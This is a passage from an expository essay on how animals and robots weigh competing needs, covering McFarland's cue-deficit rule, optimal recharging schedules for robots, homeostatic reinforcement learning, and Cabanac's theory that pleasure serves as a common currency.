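The last two strategies in the table differ only when the agent's preferred resource is out of view, yet one did poorly and the other did about as well as the cue-deficit rule. What the agent does in that situation must therefore explain the difference. Calculating the cost was of little use to an agent that then ignored food it could see to look for water. The success of the nearest-resource strategy also suggests that in many of these environments agents did well to take whatever was close.

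The cue-deficit rule includes some of this opportunism. When the two deficits are equal, the agent pursues the resource with the stronger cue, which is usually the nearer one. When neither resource is in view and the ambient cues are equal, the agent searches for whichever it needs more. The rule therefore resembles each of its two simplest rivals in different situations.

Spier concluded that the cue-deficit rule "performs very well in all the environments". The strategy with the fallback beat it in only one, where 20 resources were scattered and the agent could see only a short way. A likely reason is that a cue-deficit agent can still leave a visible resource to search for a hidden one. With a water deficit of 1 and a water cue of 0.5, the product of deficit and cue is 0.5 for water. If food is out of sight with a deficit of 8 and an ambient cue of 0.1, its product is 0.8, and the agent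 walks away from the water. The agent with the fallback would drink first, and it loses little time by doing so when resources are scattered everywhere.

Wawerla reads the graphs less favourably to the cue-deficit rule than Spier does, because he finds that the strategy with the fallback did about as well overall. On that reading, the contest supports strategies that consider both need and opportunity, but does not specifically favour multiplying the two. The cue-deficit agent, which only compared two products, also kept up with an agent that predicted both deficits and squared them.

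### Learning when to work

A designer who uses any of these rules has to supply numbers, such as the rate at which a robot recharges. Steels came to think that nobody could work these out in advance for the Brussels robots. The batteries' behaviour and the time a robot needed to reach the charger were both unpredictable. He cites McFarland and Bösser's models of optimal behaviour, but says that in practice the robots had to learn their settings.

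In one experiment, each robot adjusted a number that determined how readily it went for the boxes. If its battery was full and the station still had energy left, it lowered the number a little and worked less in the next cycle. If it couldn't get enough charge, it raised the number. A single robot gradually adapted its cycle to the arena this way.

Two robots together sometimes came to share the work equally, but sometimes one ended up doing twice as much as the other. If robot A happens to work slightly less, robot B has less energy available and responds by working more. This leaves more energy for A, which then works even less. The process has a limit, because if B ran out of energy and stopped, A would run out too. Each robot responded appropriately to its own battery level, but neither could detect that the division was unequal.

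In a simulated version of the arena, Steels started with a robot that could move forward, turn towards the charger and turn towards a box, and had it learn when to do each. The robot tried random links between a sensor and a behaviour, such as turning more strongly towards the charger as the battery ran down. After a short trial, it calculated the midpoint between the highest and lowest battery levels recorded, and kept the link if this midpoint was higher than before. Steels started the robot in a small, easy arena and made conditions harder as it learned.

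The midpoint is a questionable measure of success. With a battery of 10 units, a link that lets the charge swing between 1 and 10 has a midpoint of 5.5, so it would score higher than a link that keeps the charge between 4 and 6, even though it brings the robot much closer to a standstill. McFarland's squared cost would be lower for the steadier robot, because the average squared deficit at the two extremes is 40.5 for the first link and 26 for the second.

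Andreas Birk, who also worked in the Brussels laboratory, objected that Steels's measure was too slow to help a robot in immediate danger and that what the robot learned depended on how long the trials lasted. He added a faster signal based on power consumption. A robot pushing against a wall uses more power, and one that has just touched the charger draws less from its battery, so a sudden change shows whether the last action was a mistake. Wawerla notes that Birk published no performance results and that it is unclear whether he tested the method.

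In 1998, Spier and McFarland added learning to the d·r·k rule itself. They put a simulated agent in a Skinner box, a cage in which psychologists train rats to press levers for food. The agent had two levers that produced different resources, and it had to learn the availability and accessibility of both resources.

It learned by the delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If the agent estimates a rate of 0, observes 4 and moves a quarter of the way, its new estimate is 1, and a second observation of 4 raises it to 1.75. Because the resource arrived some time after the agent pressed the lever, the program also kept a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, and gave more credit to actions with a stronger trace. If the trace halves at every step, an action taken three steps before the reward gets an eighth as much credit as one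 rewarded immediately.

Spier argued that the agent could reproduce an effect called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for a food, and later, away from the lever, the food makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses less, although illness has never followed pressing. Many psychologists take this as evidence that the rat has some representation of the food it expects. The d·r·k rule gives a simpler account. If the illness reduces r for that food to zero, the product for pressing the lever is also zero, however hungry the rat is.

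However, the simulated agent never became ill. Spier and McFarland set the value to zero themselves, which Wawerla finds unsatisfactory in a model of an animal with a body. Setting the value by hand leaves out how a rat connects feeling sick with something it ate earlier. Wawerla also thinks they clearly showed the agent learning accessibility but did not show it learning availability. A robot out of sight of its charger most needs to learn availability, because otherwise its designer has to guess the ambient cue.

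## What later robots changed: planning, switching costs and learning, 1999 to 2026

The Brussels robots ran indoors on electricity that people supplied. McFarland's next robot was meant to work outdoors and catch its own food. *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (Kelly, Holland and colleagues, 1999), which McFarland co-wrote, described robots that would hunt slugs on farmland and ferment the bodies into biogas to fuel a generator.

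Slugs are slow, have no shell and are a serious pest. A field of winter wheat can hold up to 200 of them per square metre, so in McFarland's terms their availability is high. The difficulty was accessibility, because a heavy robot uses a lot of energy on soft ground. The engineers therefore planned to leave the fermenter in one place and gave the robot an arm 1.5 metres long, so that it could search a wide area without driving. The robot searched for slugs with a camera on the arm, under red light that makes slugs look bright and grass look dark. Stones look bright too, so the program drew a square around each bright patch, as wide as the patch was long, and checked how much of the square the patch filled. A stretched-out slug fills much less of its square than a stone does.

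The robot never fed itself. The University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, which describes the project's final state in May 2001, reports that the prototype could find slugs in the laboratory and "almost collect" them, though the slug in these trials was plastic. The gripper could not reach into deep dips in the ground, and the robot had no means of finding its way back to a fermenter, which was still only planned. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* assesses the arm more favourably but reports that the fuel system would never have produced enough energy. The diet was part of the problem. Chris Melhuish, one of the robot's builders, told Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* that the microbes needed some starch or "the odd leaf" as well as meat.

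McFarland joined Melhuish in planning a successor, EcoBot, which would digest its food on board in microbial fuel cells, where bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, which ran for 12 days on eight cells with one dead fly in each. The cells produced too little power for continuous movement, so the robot stood still while its capacitors charged to an upper threshold, then crept towards a light and radioed a temperature reading until the charge fell to a lower threshold. It sent a reading about every 14 minutes.

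This resembles McFarland and Spier's basic cycle without the search for fuel. People put in the flies and moistened the electrodes every morning, and the robot rested when its circuit made it, not because it decided to. EcoBot-III had a gut that could take in food and expel waste. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues reported in *EcoBot-III* (2010) that it ran on sludge for 7 days before a mechanical failure required human help.

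### Looking further than the next meal

None of these robots had to make a difficult choice between working and eating. Jens Wawerla and Richard Vaughan, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, studied that choice in simulation, where a robot could charge reliably. They thought McFarland's tools were not enough for it, because the cue-deficit rule only reacts to the present moment. A robot that follows the rule can't account for the future cost of travelling to another site and back.

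Wawerla also objected that a state space does not supply a cost function. He imagines being half a litre short of water with his body temperature exactly right, and asks whether he would be better off getting the water if it meant warming up by one degree. The lethal boundary doesn't help, because both states lie well inside it. This is fair criticism of the state space, but Sibly and McFarland had added a cost function to it in 1976, with a coefficient for each deficit. They lacked a way to find the coefficients for a particular robot. Wawerla avoided the problem by judging his robots only on the work they did for their owner.

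He and Vaughan had begun with a robot that must visit a long list of places in a given order, like a boat taking water samples around a lake. It can recharge fully at a single charging station, or stop anywhere and recharge slowly from solar panels. They compared three ways of deciding when to visit the station.

With a fixed threshold, the robot goes to the station whenever its charge is below what it would need to get there from the most distant place on the list. This makes the robot far too cautious most of the time. A robot with an adaptive threshold checks whether it has enough charge to visit the next place and then reach the station.

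The third method, rate maximisation, comes from a model of foraging animals. The robot compares the energy it would gain per minute by recharging now with what it would gain by recharging on each later leg that it could reach before its battery is empty. Suppose driving uses 1 unit a minute and the station supplies 2 units a minute. The battery has room for 5 units, and the detour to the station takes an extra minute. Recharging now would bring a net 4 units in 3.5 minutes, or 1.1 a minute. On the next leg the battery will have room for 8 units, but the detour will take 4 minutes, so the robot would gain a net 4 units in 8 minutes, or 0.5 a minute. It should go now, with its battery half full. If the later detour took only half a minute, the robot would gain 1.7 units a minute by waiting, so it should wait.

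For lists of 20 places, Wawerla could also find the best possible plan by trying every combination, which let him measure how much longer each method took than that plan. He then repeated the test with errors of up to 70 per cent in the robot's estimates of its driving costs.

| Method | Extra time, correct estimates | Extra time, wrong estimates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed threshold | 47.5% | 70.6% |
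| Adaptive threshold | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Rate maximisation | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The averages cover 50 random maps and a wide range of batteries and currents. Nobody could compute the best plan for lists of 1,000 places, but on those lists the fixed threshold took about 56 per cent longer than rate maximisation, and the adaptive threshold about 15 per cent longer. When the places lay in a circle around the station, the fixed threshold took 170 per cent longer than the best plan, and rate maximisation took 1 per cent longer.

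Most of the benefit of planning comes from looking ahead no further than one battery charge. To plan even that far, the robot has to know where the next places to visit are and how far away the charging station is, information the Brussels robots did not have.

### When work loses value with delay

A robot that maximises its energy intake gets the most work done in the long run, but it ignores when the work gets done. Rescuing trapped miners is worth much less tomorrow than today. Wawerla and Vaughan's 2008 model multiplies the value of work by a factor β, slightly less than 1, for every second that passes. If β is 0.97, work loses half its value in 23 seconds.

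The robot starts at the charger with an empty battery. It charges, drives to the work site, works until it has just enough energy to return, and drives back. Three quantities determine how long it should charge:

- k1 is the rate of charging divided by the rate at which work uses energy
- k2 is the rate at which driving uses energy, divided by the same working rate
- τd is the driving time in one direction

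Consider a robot that will make only one trip. If it charges for an extra second, it starts work a second later, so it loses a second of work at the beginning. At the end it gains 1 + k1 seconds, because it both started later and has more energy. The extra second is worthwhile as long as the work at the end, though less valuable, adds up to more than the work lost at the beginning. The robot should therefore charge enough to keep working until the value of work has fallen to 1/(k1 + 1) of what it was at the start. The time this takes is the logarithm of 1/(k1 + 1) to the base β. Adding the energy for the round trip and converting to charging time gives

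best charging time = [log_β(1/(k1 + 1)) + 2·τd·k2] / k1

With k1 = k2 = 0.5, β = 0.97 and a drive of 85 seconds, the robot should work for 13.3 seconds, until the value has fallen by a third. The round trip uses as much energy as 85 seconds of work, so the robot should charge for (13.3 + 85)/0.5, or about 197 seconds. Wawerla and Vaughan print 86.6 seconds for this example, which is correct for a drive of 30 seconds. With a drive of 85 seconds, a robot that charged for only 86.6 seconds could not get to the site and back. In his thesis, Wawerla changed k1 to 1 and correctly gave 107.8 seconds.

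The distance to the site affects how long the robot should charge, because a longer journey takes more energy, but it doesn't affect how long the robot should work.

If the robot repeats the trip for ever, a long charge also delays every later period of work, so it should charge for less time. There is no neat formula for this case, but a program can try each possible charging time. Wawerla and Vaughan simulated an office robot with the same k1, k2 and driving time, a battery that takes 5,040 seconds to fill, and a β of 0.9997, which halves the value of work in about 39 minutes. Their model gives the following totals, where 1 is the value of a second's work done at the very beginning:

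| Charging time per visit | Value of a single trip | Value of endless trips |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,219 seconds (24% of a full charge) | 328 | 751 |
| 2,873 seconds (57%) | 457 | 624 |
| 5,040 seconds (full) | 371 | 413 |

A robot that filled its battery at every visit would therefore lose about 45 per cent of its potential lifetime value. In the simulation, where driving times varied by a few seconds, the best charging times were 2,880 seconds for a single trip and 1,170 seconds for repeated trips. The second is 4 per cent below the prediction, but the total value in the model is almost the same as at the predicted time.

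The robot also has to decide how far to let its battery run down. Stopping early would only postpone some of the work, so Wawerla and Vaughan consider only two options. The robot can work until it has exactly enough energy to reach the charger, or it can use that energy for work too and never return.

With β at 0.9997, the best one-way trip is worth about 469 and returning to recharge indefinitely is worth 751, so the robot should return. If β is 0.99, work loses half its value in 69 seconds, so little value would remain by the time the robot had driven back, recharged and resumed work. A one-way trip is then worth 2.7 and endless returns only 1.1. The two strategies are equal at a β of about 0.9979, when the value of work halves every five and a half minutes, and the simulated robots switched between them at nearly the same point.

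Biologists have studied a similar choice in animals, between breeding once and dying, as Pacific salmon do, and breeding repeatedly, as most mammals do. Wawerla recounts how Lamont Cole calculated in 1954 that an animal with a single yearly litter would gain no more from living to breed every year than from adding one offspring to that litter. This made it puzzling that so many animals breed repeatedly. In the 1970s, Charnov and Schaffer pointed out that Cole had assumed adults and young survive equally well. Adults usually survive much better, so living to breed again is worth more than Cole calculated.

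For McFarland, a self-sufficient robot stays inside the lethal boundary. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot may deliberately cross it, because its owner cares about the work, not the robot. But their calculation leaves out the cost of replacing a stranded robot. An owner who had to buy a new one after each trip would also want it to return at lower values of β.

In the model, energy also has value only through the work it makes possible. Toda had wanted his Fungus Eater to value fungus in this way, and in a world with constant rates the calculation supplies the exchange rate he left out. However, the calculation assumes that the robot knows every rate and distance in advance, and it covers only one kind of work. An animal with several needs in an unfamiliar place has to learn what each action does for it.

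### Reward as a fall in the deficit

Reinforcement learning is a way for a program to find out by trial which actions bring the highest total of some number, called the reward. The designer normally decides what earns a reward, such as a point for each can. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed calculating it from the state of the body. Each internal variable has a set point, its best level. The distance of the body's state from the set points is called the drive, written D, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

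reward = D(before) − D(after)

The drive is the m-th root of the sum of the deficits, each raised to the power n. With n = 2 and m = 1, this is McFarland's cost function, F² + W². The zebra with a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 4 had a cost of 52. Six minutes of drinking would lower the cost to 48.96, a reward of 3.04, while six minutes of eating would give a reward of 2.36. The zebra no longer has to know how fast it can eat or drink, since it can try both and learn which gives the larger reward.

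Keramati and Gutkin chose n greater than m and m greater than 1, which makes the needs interact. With n = 4 and m = 2, lowering the same zebra's food deficit from 6 to 5 gives a reward of 9.7 when its water deficit is 4, but only 4.7 when its water deficit is 8. With McFarland's squares, the reward would be 11 in both cases. Keramati and Gutkin compare this interaction to real animals, in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

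They also proved that an agent that maximises its total reward minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided it discounts the future. Suppose each reward counts for γ times as much as one a step earlier. Adding up all the rewards, most of the terms cancel and leave

total reward = D(start) − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of all later values of D)

The starting drive is fixed, so the agent can increase its reward only by reducing the later drives. But if γ is 1, the last term disappears, and the reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes.

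Suppose one robot lowers its drive from 4 to 0 at once and keeps it there. Another lets its drive rise from 4 to 9, stays there for a step, and then lowers it to 0. Without discounting, the first robot's total reward is 4 and the second's is −5 + 0 + 9, which is also 4, so the total includes no penalty for the second robot's time near the lethal boundary. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first robot's total is still 4, but the second's is only 2.29.

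Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. This explanation holds only if an animal's reward is the change in its drive. McFarland added up the deficits themselves rather than the changes in them, so a zebra minimising McFarland's cost would avoid the second robot's course without any discounting.

Learning lets an agent prepare for a deficit before it occurs, which neither the d·r·k rule nor the cue-deficit rule can do. When experimenters gave animals alcohol after a distinctive signal, the animals' temperature fell sharply on the first day but hardly at all after eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the temperature rose above normal because the animals had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming itself early reduced the later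 drop in temperature.

The reward has to arrive soon after the action for the agent to connect the two, but food takes time to digest. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that animals calculate the reward from an estimate based on taste. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when they received it by mouth, but not when the same amount went through a tube into the stomach. Saccharin has the opposite effect because it tastes like a source of energy but provides none. In McFarland's terms, the taste-based estimate belongs to the goal function and the effect on the body to the cost function, and the two functions diverge when the estimate is wrong.

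An agent that learns by trial may also die of an error, which is why Wawerla considered such methods unsuitable during a robot's lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin reply that an agent starting in a moderate state will seldom take many steps in a bad direction before it turns back and learns to avoid it. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time. The farthest any agent got from the set point was 61 units. All of them would have survived if the lethal boundary were at 100 units, but at least one would have died if it were at 60. The simulated agents could also turn back at any step, whereas a robot's battery keeps running down until the robot reaches a charger.

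### Learned cycles in simulated agents and robots

In *Hedonic Value* (2013), Cos, Cañamero and colleagues gave a simulated agent three internal variables: nutrition, stamina and restlessness. It could correct them by eating, resting in a shelter and interacting with objects. One part of the program, the actor, chose among these activities. Another part, the critic, predicted the reward and corrected the actor when the prediction was wrong.

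Their reward also depends on the fall in drive, but they divide that fall by the drive that remains and scale the result according to how often the agent comes across objects. The division reverses McFarland's priorities. With a squared cost, reducing a deficit from 6 to 5 lowers the cost by 11, and reducing it from 2 to 1 lowers it by 3. With the division, and leaving the scaling aside, the rewards for these reductions are 0.2 and 1. The agent therefore gets most of its reward when the deficit is nearly gone, which fits poorly with Cos and colleagues' own observation that food is most pleasant on an empty stomach.

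The agent still learned sensible cycles. Cos and colleagues counted the activities it needed to get from a poor state back to a comfortable one, a measure of effectiveness they took from McFarland and Spier's cycles. It needed 11 activities, the fewest possible, when every object could serve every need, 18 when objects were more specialised, and 26 when objects were rare and each served only one need.

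In the easiest world, the trained agent served its most urgent need in 72 per cent of its decisions, and the program made it choose at random in 20 per cent. The d·r·k rule would produce much the same behaviour in that world, because when all resources are equally plentiful and equally easy to take in, the need with the largest deficit also has the largest product.

Larger neural networks have since made it possible to learn from camera images and control many joints at once. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) describe simulated agents that learned to coordinate their whole bodies without being rewarded for moving. The agents had to move to reach food, which lowered their drive. Yoshida and colleagues also report that the method has worked on a physical robot.

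They point out that an agent may have to make one variable worse to improve another. A fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system defeat an infection. A rule based only on each action's immediate effect on the deficits would never produce a fever, but an agent that has learned the long-term total can accept one, much as Wawerla's sampling robot accepts a detour.

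*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a 2025 simulation study, extends the approach to pairs of agents. In one version, the agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. A robot that can read its partner's battery level still has no reason to help unless that level affects its own drive. The two Brussels robots that ended up dividing their work unequally could not read each other's battery levels, and neither robot's drive depended on the other's level.

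*Interoceptive machine framework*, a 2026 proposal, would make such internal variables the main reward for artificial systems in general. It contrasts this with rewarding curiosity, which gives a robot less and less to do as its surroundings become familiar, whereas a robot with a battery always has a reason to act.

### Where the cost is written down

These systems keep McFarland's state space, with one axis for each internal variable, along with a cost that rises as the agent gets further from its best state. Yoshida and colleagues write that if an agent already knew how its body and surroundings worked, its task would be an optimal control problem with the drive as the cost function. The d·r·k rule comes from this kind of problem. McFarland's agents needed separate numbers for the availability and accessibility of each resource, but in these systems both affect behaviour through what the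 agent has learned.

Wawerla's question about the half litre of water and the degree of temperature still applies. As in McFarland's scheme, evolution or a designer has to set how many degrees count as much as a litre, and now has to set the exponents too.

Designers can give each need its own learner instead of combining the needs into a single drive. In work by Zack Dulberg and co-workers, published in 2023 and described by Yoshida and colleagues, these learners compete to choose the next action. The results suggest that this works better than a single learner in complex environments. No part of such an agent calculates a total cost, but the learners' preferences must still be on a common scale so that the agent can choose between them.

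The zebra with a balance beam inside it followed the d·r·k rule without containing the cost function from which a theorist had derived the rule. A homeostatic learner does contain a cost function, because its program calculates the drive after every action and uses the change to adjust the network. The robot needs this calculation only while it is learning. Once training is over, the designer can switch off the learning and delete the drive function, and the robot will go on eating and resting exactly as before. Cos and colleagues' actor would still score each activity and usually choose the highest, so it would still compare activities on a common scale.

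## Whether weighing needs requires felt pleasure: Cabanac and McFarland

Michel Cabanac, a physiologist at Laval University in Quebec, thought that ethologists could work out which choice was best for an animal, and sometimes show that the animal made it, but didn't explain how the animal decided. Cabanac (1991), in *Pleasure*, agreed with McFarland and Sibly that a creature with conflicting needs has to rank them using a common currency, and proposed that this currency is pleasure. On this view, people and animals do whatever brings the largest sum of pleasure, with displeasure counting as negative. They tolerate one unsatisfied need when satisfying another is pleasant enough to make up for it.

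Cabanac meant the theory to cover far more than food and warmth. In an interview for Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004), he said pleasure lets people make "any, and I mean any, decision in our lives".

The theory starts from the observation that the same thing can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body, an effect Cabanac named alliesthesia. Someone who is too cold enjoys moderate warmth on the skin, and someone who is too hot dislikes it. The pleasure of warmth is strong only while the body is returning to its normal temperature. Similarly, a flavour delicious before a meal may be unpleasant after it.

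In McFarland's terms, pleasure of this kind behaves like the marginal cost, which shrinks along with the deficit. A creature that always did the most pleasant thing could therefore come close to following the d·r·k rule without knowing anything about its own physiology, as long as its pleasure also reflected how fast it could take in each resource. Cabanac's example is a working man who doesn't know his blood glucose level but takes a break at the right time because he pays attention to how he feels.

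Adding pleasures together also explains why people do unpleasant things. Suppose a meal would raise a person's pleasure from food from 1 to 6, but fetching it means a cold walk that lowers the pleasure of warmth from 2 to −1. Staying at home gives 1 + 2 = 3, and going gives 6 − 1 = 5, so the person goes.

### Ratings and choices

If a theorist infers pleasure from choices, the claim that people choose what is most pleasant can't be wrong. Cabanac avoided this circularity by asking volunteers to rate their pleasure in some sessions and letting them choose in others.

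In one experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climatic chamber. They rated their fatigue and thermal comfort separately at 25 combinations of slope and temperature, and the experimenters added the two ratings. In later sessions, the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature, and the volunteers chose the other. One volunteer chose a slope of 23.5 per cent when the temperature was fixed at 10 °C, and a temperature of 26 °C when the treadmill was level. Both choices fell where the summed ratings were positive.

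In another experiment, people climbed 300 metres on a treadmill while controlling either its speed or its slope. Their choices matched the sum of the discomfort in their legs and chest better than they matched either discomfort alone, which supports the idea that people add discomforts together.

An automatic system for regulating body temperature could also explain these results. Walking uphill produces heat, and the volunteers on the treadmill produced more of it the colder the chamber was. Cabanac regarded the agreement between pleasure and physiology as support for the theory, and perhaps it is, but it makes it hard to tell which of the two determined the volunteers' choices.

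Setting the cold against a video game avoided this difficulty, since nobody has a physiological need to play one. Twelve people took part in three sessions each. In one they played for an hour and rated their enjoyment every five minutes. In another they rated the temperature of the chamber as it fell from 25 °C to 7 °C over an hour. In the third they had both the game and the cold, and could leave whenever they wanted.

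If people maximise the sum of their pleasures, they should leave when the displeasure of the cold equals the pleasure of the game. Cabanac calculated this moment for each person from the ratings in the separate sessions. The predicted times ranged from about five minutes to more than an hour and correlated with the actual times at 0.977. People typically stayed about five minutes longer than predicted, during which the chamber would have cooled by about another degree and a half. Cabanac suggested that the displeasure of the cold took this long to clearly exceed the pleasure of playing. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperatures did not predict when people would leave.

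The participants were told only to use positive numbers for pleasure and negative numbers for displeasure, not how to compare the cold with the game. If someone had overrated the pleasure of the game and underrated the displeasure of the cold, Cabanac would have predicted the wrong leaving time. The accuracy of his predictions is therefore good evidence that people can rate a game and a cold room on one scale, and that these ratings are related to when they leave.

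The match between the ratings and the departures is weaker evidence that the feeling makes the decision. An unconscious process might assign values to the game and the cold, and those values might produce both the ratings and the decision to leave. The ratings would then predict the departures just as well without causing them, as a car's fuel gauge predicts when the engine will stop without stopping it.

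In *Money versus pain* (1986), Cabanac asked ten men to sit against a wall without a seat, which makes the thighs hurt after about 15 seconds. The men received a lump sum in one of the six sessions, and between 0.2 and 7.8 French francs for every 20 seconds in the others. Each rate was two and a half times the one below it, and each increase added roughly the same number of seconds, so endurance rose with the logarithm of the pay rate. The men's pain ratings rose steadily with time.

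Cabanac assumed that people in such experiments give up when the discomfort outweighs the pleasure of the money they expect. But the men rated only their pain, not that pleasure. If pain grows steadily over time and endurance grows with the logarithm of pay, then the pleasure of the pay must also grow with its logarithm, or the theory is false. Cabanac could infer this pleasure only from when the men gave up, just as the inverse optimality approach infers costs from behaviour. The inferred pleasure therefore can't also explain why they gave up when they did.

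An anonymous referee of the 1991 paper objected that people go on diets, sit through unpleasant courses and make sacrifices for their relatives. Cabanac replied that these are conflicts of motivation like those in the experiments, in which people accept displeasure for a larger pleasure. That may be true of many dieters, but unless someone measures the pleasure people expect, the theory would fit any sacrifice.

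### Rats and iguanas in the cold

Rats can't rate their pleasure, and Cabanac says that in animals choice is the measure of pleasure. In an experiment he ran with K. G. Johnson, rats could feed for two hours a day, always with ordinary chow available in their warm shelter. Once a week, much tastier food was also available at the end of a zigzag maze, 16 metres away, in moving air at −15 °C.

The rats ran out for short meals and rushed back to the shelter between them. They ate as much as half of that day's food in a place that could have killed them if they had stayed. They rubbed their ears, and some got frostbite there and on the tips of their tails. They made only one or two trips for less tasty food and stayed a shorter time.

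Hunger alone can't explain the trips, because the rats had free chow at home. They must have weighed the taste of the food against the cold. It is harder to say whether they enjoyed the taste. In the video game experiment, Cabanac had people's ratings of pleasure, which could have disagreed with their choices. With the rats, the choice was the only evidence of pleasure, so no result could have shown a rat choosing the less pleasant course. A rat that felt no pleasure but automatically gave rich food a high value, because such food was scarce for its ancestors, would have made the same trips.

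Balasko and Cabanac (1998), in *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict*, put young green iguanas in a similar position. They had standard food in a warm refuge but had to go out into the cold to reach lettuce. Cold is more serious for a lizard, which depends on its surroundings for warmth, but the design has the same gap.

Cabanac himself calls the summing of pleasures "hardly conscious", and he counts how little thought it requires as an advantage of the theory. As evidence, he mentions that animals can acquire an aversion to a food while asleep or under anaesthesia. But if an anaesthetised animal can learn to avoid a food, then avoiding a food is weak evidence that the animal felt anything when it learned to.

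### McFarland's two models

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), McFarland approached animal minds through robot design. The book begins with a robot night watchman that has to recognise intruders, call for help and budget its energy. McFarland then adds one ability after another to find out what the robot would need before its owners could hold it accountable for its actions.

McFarland contrasts two models of trade-offs, the hedonic model and the automaton model. In the hedonic model, which is Cabanac's view, feelings from different parts of the body combine in some way, and the animal adjusts its behaviour to maximise pleasure and minimise displeasure. In the automaton model, evolution or a designer has tuned the system to reach the best compromise without combining feelings in this way. The maximised quantity is explicit only in the hedonic model.

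McFarland counts information as explicit only if some physical thing carries it and something or someone uses it. A shopping list meets this standard when a shopper reads it. A habit of walking home past the bakery may lead to the same purchases, but no part of the habit stands for bread.

The two models can predict exactly the same behaviour. A zebra may leave the water hole at the same moment whether grass now seems more attractive to it or an unfelt weighing of its needs has shifted in favour of grass, so we can't tell which model is right by watching zebras.

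McFarland also sets a high standard for subjective experience: "The agent is the recipient of experience, and knows it." Someone who rolls over in their sleep to take the weight off a sore shoulder does not meet it, although the movement looks like a response to pain. A fish's struggling on a hook doesn't show whether the fish meets it. By this definition, a sum of pleasures that is hardly conscious would barely count as experience, so Cabanac and McFarland disagree partly about what should count as experience. The definition may well be too strict, because a baby with colic seems to be in pain whether or not it knows that it is the one feeling the pain.

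People, unlike fish, can say why they chose something. McFarland therefore looked closely at experiments in which people earned money by enduring discomfort or paid for sandwiches they found more or less tasty. He pointed out that a subliminal process can take the place of a conscious motive even in humans, and concluded that a trade-off involving money need not include a conscious step. The video game results are harder to dismiss than the sandwich results, because the ratings came from separate sessions and predicted the choices well, but they don't rule out a subliminal process either.

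McFarland thought the evidence did not yet settle whether animals have feelings, even in the case of his own dog, Border. In case after case he found that one could explain what an animal did without crediting it with an explicit belief or feeling, but he did not conclude that animals feel nothing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reviewed the book for *BioScience* in 2009, admired this caution but wondered whether the hedonic and automaton models are as distinct as they first appear. As a functionalist, Dennett holds that what makes something a belief or a feeling is the role it plays in the whole system. He is therefore willing to credit an animal with a belief that is only implicit in how it works, so McFarland's distinction between implicit and explicit matters much less to him. Dennett also remarked that McFarland's definition of cognition, which requires explicit representations,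 might exclude hand-eye coordination and finding one's way home without a map.

The cue-deficit rule supports Dennett's doubt. A robot that follows the rule keeps its total cost low, but this cost is implicit because nothing in the robot represents it. The products of cue and deficit, however, are explicit even by McFarland's standard, because they are numbers in the robot's memory that the program uses to choose what to do. Whether the robot counts as an automaton therefore depends on which quantity we take it to be maximising.

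### The argument from robots

Robots that manage their needs look like counterexamples to the claim that trade-offs require pleasure. One can set out the argument in four premises:

1. Some robots trade off unlike needs well.
2. They can do so without representing the total cost that their behaviour keeps low.
3. These robots have no feelings.
4. If something without feelings can trade off its needs well, then trading off needs well does not require feelings.

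It follows that an agent can trade off its needs well without felt pleasure.

The evidence that robots trade off needs well is decent but narrow. Spier and McFarland compared the cue-deficit rule only with rival strategies, not with the best possible schedule, and Wawerla's nearly optimal robots had only one battery to manage. None of these robots had as many needs as a rat. But two needs are enough for the argument, because Cabanac's experiments also set only two motives against each other. He admitted that situations with more than two had yet to be explored.

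The claim about total cost is better supported, because the d·r·k rule is optimal under a cost that the agent never represents. Some agents do represent a cost, including those that learn from a fall in their drive, but a single agent that manages without one is enough to show that weighing needs doesn't require it.

An agent without a total cost may still have a common currency, as the cue-deficit robot does in its products of cue and deficit. McFarland's two models leave no obvious place for such a robot if "explicit" and "felt" always go together. Either its products are implicit, although an engineer can print them out, or the robot is a pleasure-seeker, which seems implausible for a machine built largely of Lego. It seems better to separate the two properties, because a program can use an explicit number to make choices without that number being a feeling.

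Nobody can prove that these robots have no feelings. Their designers didn't put any in, but nobody knows exactly what that would involve. A functionalist might hold that an explicit valuation that did everything pleasure does in us would be pleasure. The products of cue and deficit in a cue-deficit robot do very little of what pleasure does. They only determine whether the robot works or refuels, while Cabanac's volunteers could report their pleasure, rate it numerically when asked, and weigh it against things as different as money and a game.

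The balance beam from the derivation of the d·r·k rule makes the same comparison with two weights and a pivot. If pleasure is just whatever settles the choice, the beam feels pleasure too. Trade-offs then require pleasure, but only because "pleasure" has been defined as whatever tips the balance. A functionalist who thinks pleasure requires more than this, such as a signal that many parts of the system can use, can deny that the beam feels anything. But then the beam makes trade-offs without pleasure, so trade-offs don't require it.

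The last premise is hard to dispute, since one counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. But the conclusion is only that an agent can weigh its needs without felt pleasure. Similarly, the Brussels robots moved on wheels, which shows that an agent can move without legs but is no evidence about whether zebras have legs. Cabanac could accept the whole argument and still maintain that animals happened to evolve pleasure as their way of weighing needs. But he could no longer infer that a rat or iguana felt something just because it made a sensible compromise between food and warmth. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, argue that the kind of trade-off and the neural mechanisms behind it both matter to whether it is evidence of sentience.

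### Whether all values meet at one point

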